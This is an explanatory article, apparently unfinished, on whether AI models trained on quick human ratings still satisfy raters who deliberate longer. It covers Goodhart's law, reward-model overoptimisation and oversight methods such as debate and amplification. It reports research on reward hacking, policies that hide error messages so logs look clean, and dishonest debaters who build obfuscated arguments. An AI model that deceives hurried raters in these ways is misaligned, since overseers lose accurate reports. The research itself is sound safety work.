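# Time-limited human feedback in AI training, and whether it holds up under longer deliberation

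## What the question is and why raters' time is limited

Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train them partly on human judgments. People read a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and training shifts the model towards answers like those. Each judgment usually takes seconds or minutes. People who later rely on the answers may spend far longer judging them, because they can reread them, check them against other sources, or follow the advice and see how it turns out. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people want, don't yet know how well answers from models trained on quick judgments hold up when people take longer to assess them.

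### How ratings become training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide into three steps. People start by comparing answers: typically a rater sees a prompt with two answers to it and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second neural network that gives any answer a numerical score r, so that its scores reproduce the raters' choices. A common formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

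P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and if A leads by one point, it has a 73% chance of winning. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy (the model in training, seen as a rule for producing answers) so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Developers often repeat the process with new answers.

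Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the policy tries, and no workforce could read them all, so a reward model scores them instead. The calculation above uses only the raters' choice. If raters spend forty seconds on an answer and miss a false claim in its sixth paragraph, the reward model learns to score such answers as if the claim were true.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists RLHF among the modern approaches, alongside direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI model judges answers against written principles. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) says that this kind of AI feedback replaces or supplements human judgments. Raters' limited time can still matter when much of the process is automated. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025),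 which presents a family of reward models, reports that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons while software curated tens of millions more, and that, for its own data, the human-verified share drove most of the gains despite being only a couple of per cent of the total. Mistakes that hurried raters make in such a pipeline may therefore affect many more comparisons than the ones they checked.

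### How long raters spend on an answer

The cleanest recent measurement of how long raters take comes from *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-two professional annotators made 4,200 judgments, each a choice between two chatbot replies in a conversation of three to five turns. The average judgment took just under a minute (56 seconds for harmlessness, 57 for helpfulness), and the medians were 48 and 47 seconds. These times exclude idle pauses longer than half a minute. Afterwards the same annotators watched a replay of their session and explained each choice aloud. The explanations averaged about five minutes, roughly five times as long as the judgments.

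Raters take longer on harder material. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult queries, and only 9% longer when they also had to mark the passages they liked and disliked. Speed also varies considerably between raters. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had participants rate pairs of stories of roughly 500 words on six dimensions, and reports median times from 108 seconds for the quickest annotator to 418 for the slowest. The Skywork annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70.

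All of those are research projects. What is public about raters at the largest developers comes mostly from workers and journalists. In 2023 raters of Bard, Google's chatbot of the time, sometimes had as little as three minutes per response, according to Bloomberg reporting that Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a newspaper investigation in which raters of Gemini, Bard's successor, describe dozens of tasks a day with ten minutes for each. The US trade union CWA, the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 data workers. Some 69% of them had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of that group felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described having five minutes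 to check a video that could run for three hours, and no pay for any minute beyond the five. (This was content review, not the rating of chatbot answers, but the same vendors handle both kinds of work.)

Human rating is still a large business. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found internal documents showing more than ten thousand contractors on some OpenAI-related projects. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, Anthropic has confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Contractors who check other contractors' work treat very fast completion as a warning sign, because it suggests that someone gave the task to a chatbot. One person who had rated for several AI companies told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. The recorded time is therefore an upper bound on how long a rater deliberated,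 and some ratings involve no deliberation at all.

Cost is a major reason raters' time is limited. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the CWA survey, half a million comparisons would cost $125,000 in wages if each took one minute and $300 million if each took five working days. A developer with a fixed budget has to trade the care behind each rating against the number of ratings, which Casper and colleagues class as an inherent trade-off in collecting human feedback. Raters also tire and lose interest, and paying them by the item rewards cutting corners.

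### The question in symbols

J_t denotes the score a judge gives an answer after deliberation time t. The notation is close to one Evans uses in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a talk from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Evans illustrates it with an imaginary judge, Alice, who has to say how likely it is that Mitt Romney cut the size of the Massachusetts government as governor. She says 50% after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after 320 seconds, 25% after 540 seconds, and 0% after days of research. Between 320 and 540 seconds, her estimate moves away from her final answer, so deliberating somewhat longer doesn't guarantee a better judgment.

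If we train a policy on J_s, the scores people give after a short time s, how does it score on J_t, the scores they give after a much longer time t?

A fall from J_s to J_t would not by itself show that the training failed. Suppose, for illustration, that slow judges gave the model 5 out of 10 before training, and that after training fast judges give it 9 and slow judges give it 7. The slow judges approve of it less than the fast judges do, but they still rate it higher than they did before training. If the slow judges instead give it 4, training has made the model worse by their judgment while making it look better to fast judges. Comparing the model with a policy trained on J_t itself, if training one were feasible, would also show how much is lost by training on J_s instead.

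The kind of mistakes fast judges make also matters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Random inconsistency like this tends to cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, so the reward model still learns the average preference. Mistakes that lean one way are worse because they don't cancel out. Casper and colleagues point out that raters' mistakes can be correlated, and that wrong answers can get higher ratings when they sound confident. Collecting more hurried ratings would not correct such a bias, and the reward model would only learn it more precisely.

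### Three things that "longer" can mean

A judge with more time may simply think harder about the same material. Suppose a chatbot's travel plan has a train arriving at 14:10 and the connection leaving at 14:05. A judge who skims the plan would approve it, but one who compares the times would reject it without needing any other information.

Research is different because it brings in facts that the answer does not contain. A video lecture with a fluent speaker and attractive slides can seem excellent after thirty seconds, but a viewer who looks up its sources may find many errors that rewatching those thirty seconds closely would not have revealed.

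Raters may also need time to see an answer's consequences. A training plan for a first marathon can read well, agree with every textbook, and still leave a particular runner injured in the ninth week. No amount of thinking or reading on the first day would have shown whether that would happen. If the runner rates the plan in week nine, the rating is hindsight feedback, a judgment made after seeing what following the answer led to. The runner may deliberate for no more than a minute, since the time went into waiting for the result.

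An experiment that Casper and colleagues describe shows why limited time should be distinguished from missing information. Researchers used RLHF to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, with raters who saw two-dimensional renderings of the scene. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of towards the object, because the two movements looked alike in the renderings. Studying the same image for an hour would not have helped the raters see the mistake, but a second camera angle would have revealed it almost immediately. The distinction is less clear in practice. Casper and colleagues add that limits on time and attention can have the same effect as missing information. For example, a rater who stops reading at page two doesn't see what is on page seven.

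A value of t therefore means little unless we know what the judge could do in that time. Evans and colleagues, working with the research organisation Ought, asked people the same questions under several time limits. In one task people could only think, while in another they could search the web.

### Considered approval is not truth

People can judge wrongly even when they take their time. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others in which people with unlimited time to find errors in a model's summaries of passages missed over half of the critical ones. Casper and colleagues classify mistakes from limited time, attention or care as "tractable", meaning that better practice within RLHF could address them, and the inability to judge difficult tasks as "fundamental". If fast approval goes wrong mainly because of haste, longer deliberation would fix it and J_t is a sensible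 target. If it goes wrong because the material is too difficult for the judge, J_t may stay close to J_s for any t that a person can manage, and the close match would be falsely reassuring.

Some tasks probably fall in the latter group already. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They put much of alignment research in this category, and warn that AI agents doing it could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anybody.

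Evans considers the objection that training should aim at truth instead of a slow judge's approval, and gives two replies. Many of the judgments that matter in the end depend on preferences, which are not objectively true or false. Even for factual claims, the labels that researchers treat as truth are expert judgments, some of them mistaken. The first reply seems stronger. Whether a bridge design is sound does not depend on anyone's approval, and researchers should use answers of that kind where they can get them. There is no such answer to which of two funeral speeches better suits a family, and what the family would think after sleeping on it is about as good a standard as exists. A great many requests to chatbots mix the two kinds of question. Researchers who want to know how slow judges would react often use an answer key instead, because five-day judgments cost much more. An answer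 key is a fair substitute on factual questions, but on other questions it provides rather little evidence about what people would approve of after deliberation.

### Where the idea comes from

The hope that AI could aim at considered approval predates today's chatbots. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents", which Evans summarises as agents that take whichever action would win the highest approval after slow judgment, for example after five days of thinking. Slow judgment can include long chains of reasoning, experiments and talks with experts, and it can weigh progress on the task together with safety and long-term effects. Rather than wait five days before every action, the agent would have to predict what that judgment would be.

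Evans names two obstacles. Slow judgments may involve mathematics, scientific experiments or moral deliberation, so predicting them in general could be as hard as building human-level AI. They also inherently take a long time to produce, so there will never be many to learn from. An alternative is to optimise signals that are easier to collect, such as quick human judgments or advertising revenue. Evans expects that this might do well at first, because those signals correlate with slow judgment, but that the two "will ultimately diverge". This is a forecast, and the talk reports no experiment in which a model trained on easily collected signals drifts away from slow judgment. Christiano was also lead author on the 2017 paper that, according to Casper and colleagues, popularised the standard form of RLHF. That method spread through the industry, and it uses human approval without the five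 days of deliberation.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since taken up the human side of the problem. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that human judgments enter at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to auditing finished systems, and that researchers have hardly studied the psychology of those judgments. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification limited by the judge's expertise. More time would ease some of these much more than others, and it would help most directly with limited attention. Time for research might add a little to a judge's expertise, and time to see the consequences of a choice might partly make up for difficulty in imagining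 them. More time seems unlikely to bring raters who want different things into agreement.

A related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), asks what human feedback signals measure, given decades of research on how people stop searching once an option looks good enough. AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, states the time question most directly. It asks whether more time for reflection helps or hurts after accounting for the fact that slower raters produce less data. Unlike Evans, the agenda assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover. It also asks whether raters can learn to spend their time where it helps most. According to the research it cites, the best strategy is to decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, and to save deliberation for the cases in between. The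 agenda asks whether people do anything like this when they judge AI outputs.

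## Theory: how training for quick approval can depart from considered approval

Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It grew out of a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. Here the measure is the fast score J_s, and the goal is a high slow score J_t. The two scores may agree quite well on an untrained model's answers. Training then selects for answers with a high J_s, and an answer can score high by being good or by looking good to someone in a hurry.

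The adage does not specify how bad the result is. The slow score may keep rising, but by less than the fast score, or it may fall below its starting value. One small mathematical model produces the first outcome, and another produces the second.

### Picking the best of many answers

Suppose an AI writes several answers to the same question and a fast judge picks the one that looks best. Suppose also that scores from fast and slow judges, measured in standard deviations from the average answer, each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and have a correlation of 0.6. An answer that scores f with fast judges then scores 0.6f with slow judges on average.

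With 16 answers to choose from, the winner's expected fast score is about 1.77 standard deviations above average, and its expected slow score is 0.6 times that, about 1.06. With 100 answers, these scores are about 2.51 and 1.50. The gap grows from 0.71 to 1.00, so anyone who relies on the fast score overestimates the winner by more as the number of answers grows. The expected slow score still rises, and would rise further with a thousand answers.

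It rises because the line relating the two scores has the same positive slope everywhere, however extreme the fast score. Fast judges' mistakes act like luck. Heavy selection favours lucky answers, but luck doesn't displace merit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general version, in which a score is the true value plus independent normal noise. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, this many points of true value:

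Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to noise with nearly 1.8 times the variance of the true value, so selection can help even when the scores contain more noise than signal. A slow judge would need only nine or ten answers to match the fast judge's result from 100. If a slow judgment costs more than about ten times as much as a fast one, the fast judge gets better results for the same money in this model.

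### Dividing effort between quality and persuasion

The selection model assumes a fixed supply of answers, but training changes what the AI writes, which makes a worse outcome possible. Suppose the AI divides 10 units of effort per answer between quality q and persuasiveness p. Slow judges aren't swayed by persuasiveness and score the answer √q, while fast judges score it √q + 2√p.

| Quality q | Persuasiveness p | Fast score | Slow score |
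|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.66 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.71 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.07 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 9 | 7.00 | 1.00 |

The fast score is highest when a little more effort would raise it equally whether spent on quality or persuasiveness. The gain per unit of effort is 1/(2√q) for quality and 1/√p for persuasiveness. These are equal when p is four times q, and since the two sum to 10, q = 2 and p = 8. Compared with an even split, this raises the fast score from 6.71 to 7.07 and lowers the slow score from 2.24 to 1.41.

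The slow score falls because the budget is fixed and the fast judge rewards persuasion, which the slow judge ignores. If persuasion took no effort, the AI could add it without losing quality, and the slow score would stay the same. A fixed budget is partly realistic, because an answer of a given length has room for only so many sentences, and a reassuring one may replace a caveat. But training can also make an AI more capable, which amounts to a bigger budget. In this model, the budget would have to grow from 10 to 25 before the split that fast judges like best earned the same slow score as the original even split.

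A high correlation between fast and slow scores before training does not prevent training on fast scores from departing from considered approval. Suppose the untrained AI always splits its effort evenly, and its answers differ only in total effort. The fast score is then exactly three times the slow score on every answer, so their correlation is 1, but training on fast scores still moves the split to 2 and 8.

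*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a much more general version. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the AI's objective includes only some of them. Under fairly broad conditions, optimizing any such objective far enough leaves the person worse off than at the start. The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. The total of all four rises at first, levels off, and then drops quickly. Rewarding any other two attributes also ends in a loss.

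Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's classic economic result that employees shift effort towards whatever their bosses can measure. They prove that an AI with finite effort puts too little into the aspects of quality that its evaluators don't cover, and they call this a structural equilibrium that no patch will remove. But their proof compares the trained AI with an ideal division of the same effort, and an AI can fall short of that ideal while still being much better than it was before training.

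Their argument about tools matters more when raters have a fixed number of minutes. An AI agent can misuse each of its tools and can also combine any two of them badly, so the number of things to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 20 tools give at least 210. A rater with time to check ten things would cover at most 18% of them with 10 tools and at most 5% with 20.

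### Over-optimising a reward model

In 2022, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured Goodhart's law in language models. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices, then optimised answers against a proxy. The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

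They described the curves in terms of how far the optimised policy had moved from the starting one. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose answers with the same probabilities and grows as they differ. For picking the best of n answers, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for its square root, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for picking the best of n answers

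R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance all the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data with n up to 1,000 and then used it to predict, successfully, what would happen up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data generally gave higher gold scores, although proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned hardly anything.

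The selection model reproduces only the α part. Its slow score rises almost in proportion to d, from 1.06 at d = 1.35 (16 answers) to 1.50 at d = 1.90 (100 answers). Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise would never make the gold score fall, so the fall must have another cause. They mainly suspect that the proxy fails on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data.

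Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold score.

How far can training safely go with a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

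√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. In their experiments a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted dependence on M fitted closely, though plain log M did nearly as well. Returns to data diminish severely. Taken literally, doubling the ceiling that a thousand comparisons allow would take about a trillion. The pattern also held up when random noise flipped about a third of the labels, which is encouraging given how often raters contradict their own earlier choices.

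These experiments measure the gap between a reward model and whoever labelled its data, and they treat the labels as correct by definition. None of them involves a hurried person. Gao and colleagues name this assumption about labels as their main limitation, because labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. If the labellers are fast judges, then J_s is the gold score, and these curves leave out the additional gap between J_s and J_t. More data can widen that gap. In the effort model, a perfect predictor of fast judgments would lead training exactly to q = 2 and p = 8, whereas a crude one might leave it at a better point.

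### How extreme the errors can be

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies depends largely on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

Suppose an answer gets an extremely high score from a quick rating. If huge rating errors almost never happen, the answer is most likely good and also moderately lucky. If the errors are heavy-tailed (large ones become rare more slowly than any exponential curve), the score most likely comes from one enormous error, and the answer's true quality is probably ordinary. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result for each case when errors are independent of true quality.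 If the tails are light enough, selecting for ever higher scores brings ever higher true quality, provided true quality has no upper limit. If the tails are heavy enough, the selected answers end up no better on average than unselected ones.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the strong assumption that the goal and the error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selection still raises the goal, even if they are correlated. But the correlation between score and goal weakens among the selected answers. In the selection model, it drops from 0.6 among all answers to about 0.23 among the top 1% by fast score. Weak agreement between fast and slow judges about a heavily selected set of answers therefore doesn't show that the selection did harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in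 which the largest errors go with the worst answers and selection drives the goal to its minimum. Fast feedback is in that position if the answers that look most impressive also tend to have the least substance.

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two real reward models. They used one to score 16,000 passages written by a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. A search for strings of text with extremely high rewards found nothing worth exploiting. This is mildly reassuring about reward models of that period, but it doesn't show how a person's quick score differs from the same person's considered one. Harm also doesn't require extreme errors. In the effort model, the slow score falls by more than a third while the fast score rises by only 5%.

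### Raters who see only part of the work

The effort model assumes that fast judges reward persuasion. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar result from a rater who is sensible but sees only part of what the AI did. The rater forms beliefs about the hidden part and scores the work by its expected value under those beliefs. Ordinary RLHF treats that score as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the policy to make its work look as good as possible.

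In one of their examples, an AI installs software and the rater reads the log. The AI can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log doesn't mention a component, the rater can't tell whether the AI skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely prefers that log to one that shows an error, so the AI learns to hide errors. Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, so a rater who doubts that the AI did the work rewards it for producing a long, detailed log, even though the rater would rather not read one.

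Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation, in which the policy raises its apparent score by making the rater overestimate it more. The second is overjustification, in which the policy makes the rater underestimate it less but loses real value by doing so. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work, which keeps the adviser well informed but leaves no time for next steps.

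Their main theorem is that one or both must occur. Take a policy that looks best but isn't best, and compare it with one that is best but doesn't look best. (The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.) The proof needs little more than subtraction:

apparent score − true value = overestimation − underestimation

The best-looking policy has a higher apparent score and a lower true value, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. This can happen even if the AI has no intention to deceive. In the effort model, overestimation is 2√p, which is zero when all effort goes into quality and 5.66 at the split that fast judges like best.

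This theory fits a rater who stops reading halfway, since the unread pages are as hidden as the redirected errors. Lang and colleagues expect partial observation to become the norm partly because checking everything an AI does takes longer and longer, and they cite experiments, taken up later, in which trained models misled people with limited time. But the theory doesn't cover a hurried rater who may read every line and still miss a contradiction, because it assumes that raters can always judge the value of what happened once they know the details.

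### Modelling what the rater believed

If developers knew what a rater believed, they could interpret the rating accordingly. In the earlier example of a simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball, a rater who approves because they believe the hand is holding the ball reveals that they value holding the ball. Training could then reward that instead of the hand's actual position. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this proposal in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Their framework also covers raters who see everything but misjudge it, so it fits hasty ratings better than the earlier framework does.

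The main obstacle is that different sets of values can predict exactly the same ratings, even with unlimited ratings and a perfect account of the rater's beliefs. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages. The ratings therefore reveal only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Lang and colleagues work out mathematically when this ambiguity vanishes, and show that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs then cause only small mistakes about values. In tests on four versions of their toy examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

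In the effort model, a developer who knows that fast judges give √q + 2√p can subtract 2√p and train on the slow score, but only if they can measure p separately. Real raters' beliefs are much harder to write down, so Lang and Forré replace beliefs about whole sequences of events with beliefs about features, such as whether a proof is correct. They show that the ambiguity disappears if the beliefs a rater forms across all observations span every combination of features that can occur. They also suggest building approximate belief models from the internal representations of large AI models, but report no experiments on this. Extending the method to time limits would presumably require a separate belief model for each length of deliberation, because a rater's beliefs about an answer change as they read.

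### When fast feedback is safe to optimise

It is almost impossible to guarantee, for every possible policy, that training for quick approval will never reduce considered approval. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and others that, trivial cases aside, optimising one reward can never lower another only if both rank all policies in the same order. Fast and slow judges would therefore have to agree about which of any two policies is better.

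A weaker condition is enough in practice. Among the answers that training can reach, a higher fast score must go with a higher expected slow score. The selection model meets this condition because the scores are jointly normal with a positive correlation. More generally, it holds if fast judges' errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and the AI cannot cause those errors on purpose. I would trust this last assumption least for persuasive text, because training favors whatever raises the score.

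Small errors in a proxy reward can also be harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to a final goal with a large reward, after which it must spend a very long time elsewhere. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate goal, the agent earns the most proxy reward by staying there forever. A rater who gives some credit for promising progress might create the same incentive.

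If fast judges overlook something that matters, developers can try to stop training from sacrificing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation is safe when the AI keeps every unmentioned attribute constant, although this is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. Their other remedy is to revise the objective often, so that it always covers what matters most at the time, and to let the AI change things only slowly between revisions. This remedy also requires that the AI not waste resources. With hurried raters, developers would need to collect new judgments as the policy changes and tell raters about the tricks it has learned.

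Developers can also stop optimising early. According to Aouad and colleagues, the allowed KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent does catastrophically badly by fully optimising a fixed proxy for good outcomes, unless the proxy contains an impractical amount of information about what people want. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, that there is some proxy for which the right amount of optimisation gives better results than the starting point. Hurried raters may not supply such a proxy. In the effort model, if an AI starts at q = 1 and p = 9, its score from slow judges rises from 1.00 to 1.41 on the way to the fast optimum. If it starts from an even split, that score falls at the first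 step. The fast score rises in both cases, so a developer would need at least some slow judgments to tell which case applies.

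## Theory: how short judgments might stand in for long deliberation

Collecting a slow judgment for every answer costs too much. But a long deliberation consists largely of small steps, many of which a person can judge in a few minutes each. If a method could combine short judgments into the verdict a long deliberation would reach, developers could train on something close to J_t at roughly the cost of J_s. Researchers have developed several such methods in theory, some with proofs.

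### Splitting a question into small ones

Amplification divides a hard question into easier ones. Suppose a town council asks whether to replace a bridge, and each person can spend only five minutes on the problem. The first person uses her five minutes to split the question into five parts, such as the bridge's condition and the cost of repairs, and to combine the answers. Five other people each take one part and split it again. If this continues for four levels, the process uses 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 judgments, or about 65 hours of thinking in total.

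Hiring 781 people for every question would save no labor, so a model gradually takes over most of the work. It first learns to answer simple questions as a person would in five minutes. A person then splits harder questions into parts, has copies of the model answer them, and combines the results. The model learns to give the combined answer directly, which is the "distillation" in the method's full name, iterated distillation and amplification. The improved model can then answer the parts of still harder questions. After four rounds, it would ideally give the same verdict as the 65-hour process, although each training example took a person only five minutes.

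In the discussion beneath *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Geoffrey Irving describes amplification, and the related method of debate, as faster ways to evaluate a large computation that one could in principle carry out in full. On this view, safety requires that the full process give good answers even when slightly disturbed, and that training produce a model that matches that process.

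### Debate and the single disputed step

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The debaters narrow their disagreement until it is small enough for the judge to settle. For example, one AI submits a large change to a program, and the other objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces through the function, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the live system uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

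Debate can save a judge from checking every step of a long argument. Suppose an AI audits 1,000 expense claims and reports that £48,310 of the spending was legitimate. Each step gives a verdict on one claim and a running total. At five minutes a step, a person would need 83 hours to check the audit. A second AI reads all of it and objects to step 412, where the first AI counted a £90 dinner as a research cost and raised the total from £19,400 to £19,490. The judge looks at the receipt, checks the addition and decides the debate in five minutes. If the final total is wrong, an honest challenger can point to at least one wrong step, while no objection should succeed if every step is right.

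The debaters can also find the mistaken step by halving. The first AI states the total after 500 claims, the second says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this with the chosen half. Ten rounds are enough to reach a single step, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of s simple logical operations can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate. The first log₂(s) bits identify the disputed operation, and the other three give its claimed result and its two inputs. That makes 13 bits for a thousand operations and 23 for a million. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and bits are a poor measure of human time. The judge takes five minutes to work out whether the dinner was legitimate, and the answer is a single bit. The paper leaves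 open how many such human value judgments a debate would need.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Real debaters have limited computing power, and an honest debater might need far more of it than a dishonest one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than carrying out the argument once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument, so a million-step audit needs no more judgments than a 1,000-step one. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge.

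The proofs treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Classic results in computer science let a weak checker verify a long calculation by a single powerful, untrusted machine, but they rely on the calculation's mathematical structure and fail in general when the calculation consults a black box. The method therefore uses two AIs, whose competition as debaters makes up for the missing structure.

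The result depends on some demanding assumptions. The AI must be able to write out its whole argument in steps that careful people could check given enough time. The debaters must also predict how people would judge any of those steps, because during training only the judge consults a real person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate what AI systems can do. After training, the debate continues without people, and users trust the first AI's answer unless the second objects.

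People also disagree, so the 2023 paper includes a version for uncertain judgments. In its example, an AI reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn excludes a study because it estimates a 75% chance that a rater would find a serious flaw in the study. If the second AI disputes that estimate, raters look at the study, and the first AI wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 75%.

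Small misstatements like these could still add up over a long argument. The proof therefore limits the argument's sensitivity with a number K. If no judgment's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 for a 1,000-step argument. In the worst case, K is as large as the number of steps. The number of judgments can also be large even when it stays constant. With K = 1, the constants in the paper's proof require the judge to collect about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, enough to catch misstatements of a fraction of a percentage point. A practical version would use much cruder checks.

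### Flaws that nobody can find

A bigger problem is that the honest debater may be unable to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when they tried debate with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could say where. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number so large that finding its prime factors is impractical. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. A quick test shows that the number has prime factors, so one of the two claims must be false. An opponent who could reliably identify the false claim for each successive range could factor the number. Without that ability, the honest debater has to guess, and the step that is finally checked is almost always true.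 They doubt that this trick would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that proving a primality test correct is much easier than factoring. They found the physics examples harder to dismiss, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying and saw no way to distinguish these from honest arguments.

In one fairly general strategy, the debater picks a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for this claim, argues that it implies the answer, and repeats the procedure. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support a false conclusion.

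Barnes and Christiano think this may limit amplification as well as debate. They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it wrong. Much expert knowledge fits neither description. For example, a doctor's long experience may justify 90% confidence in a diagnosis even if the doctor can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

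Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation because the whole argument is written out and an honest challenger can work through it. The drawback is that debaters can no longer take an argument too long to write down and explore only a small part of it.

### Betting on where the flaw is

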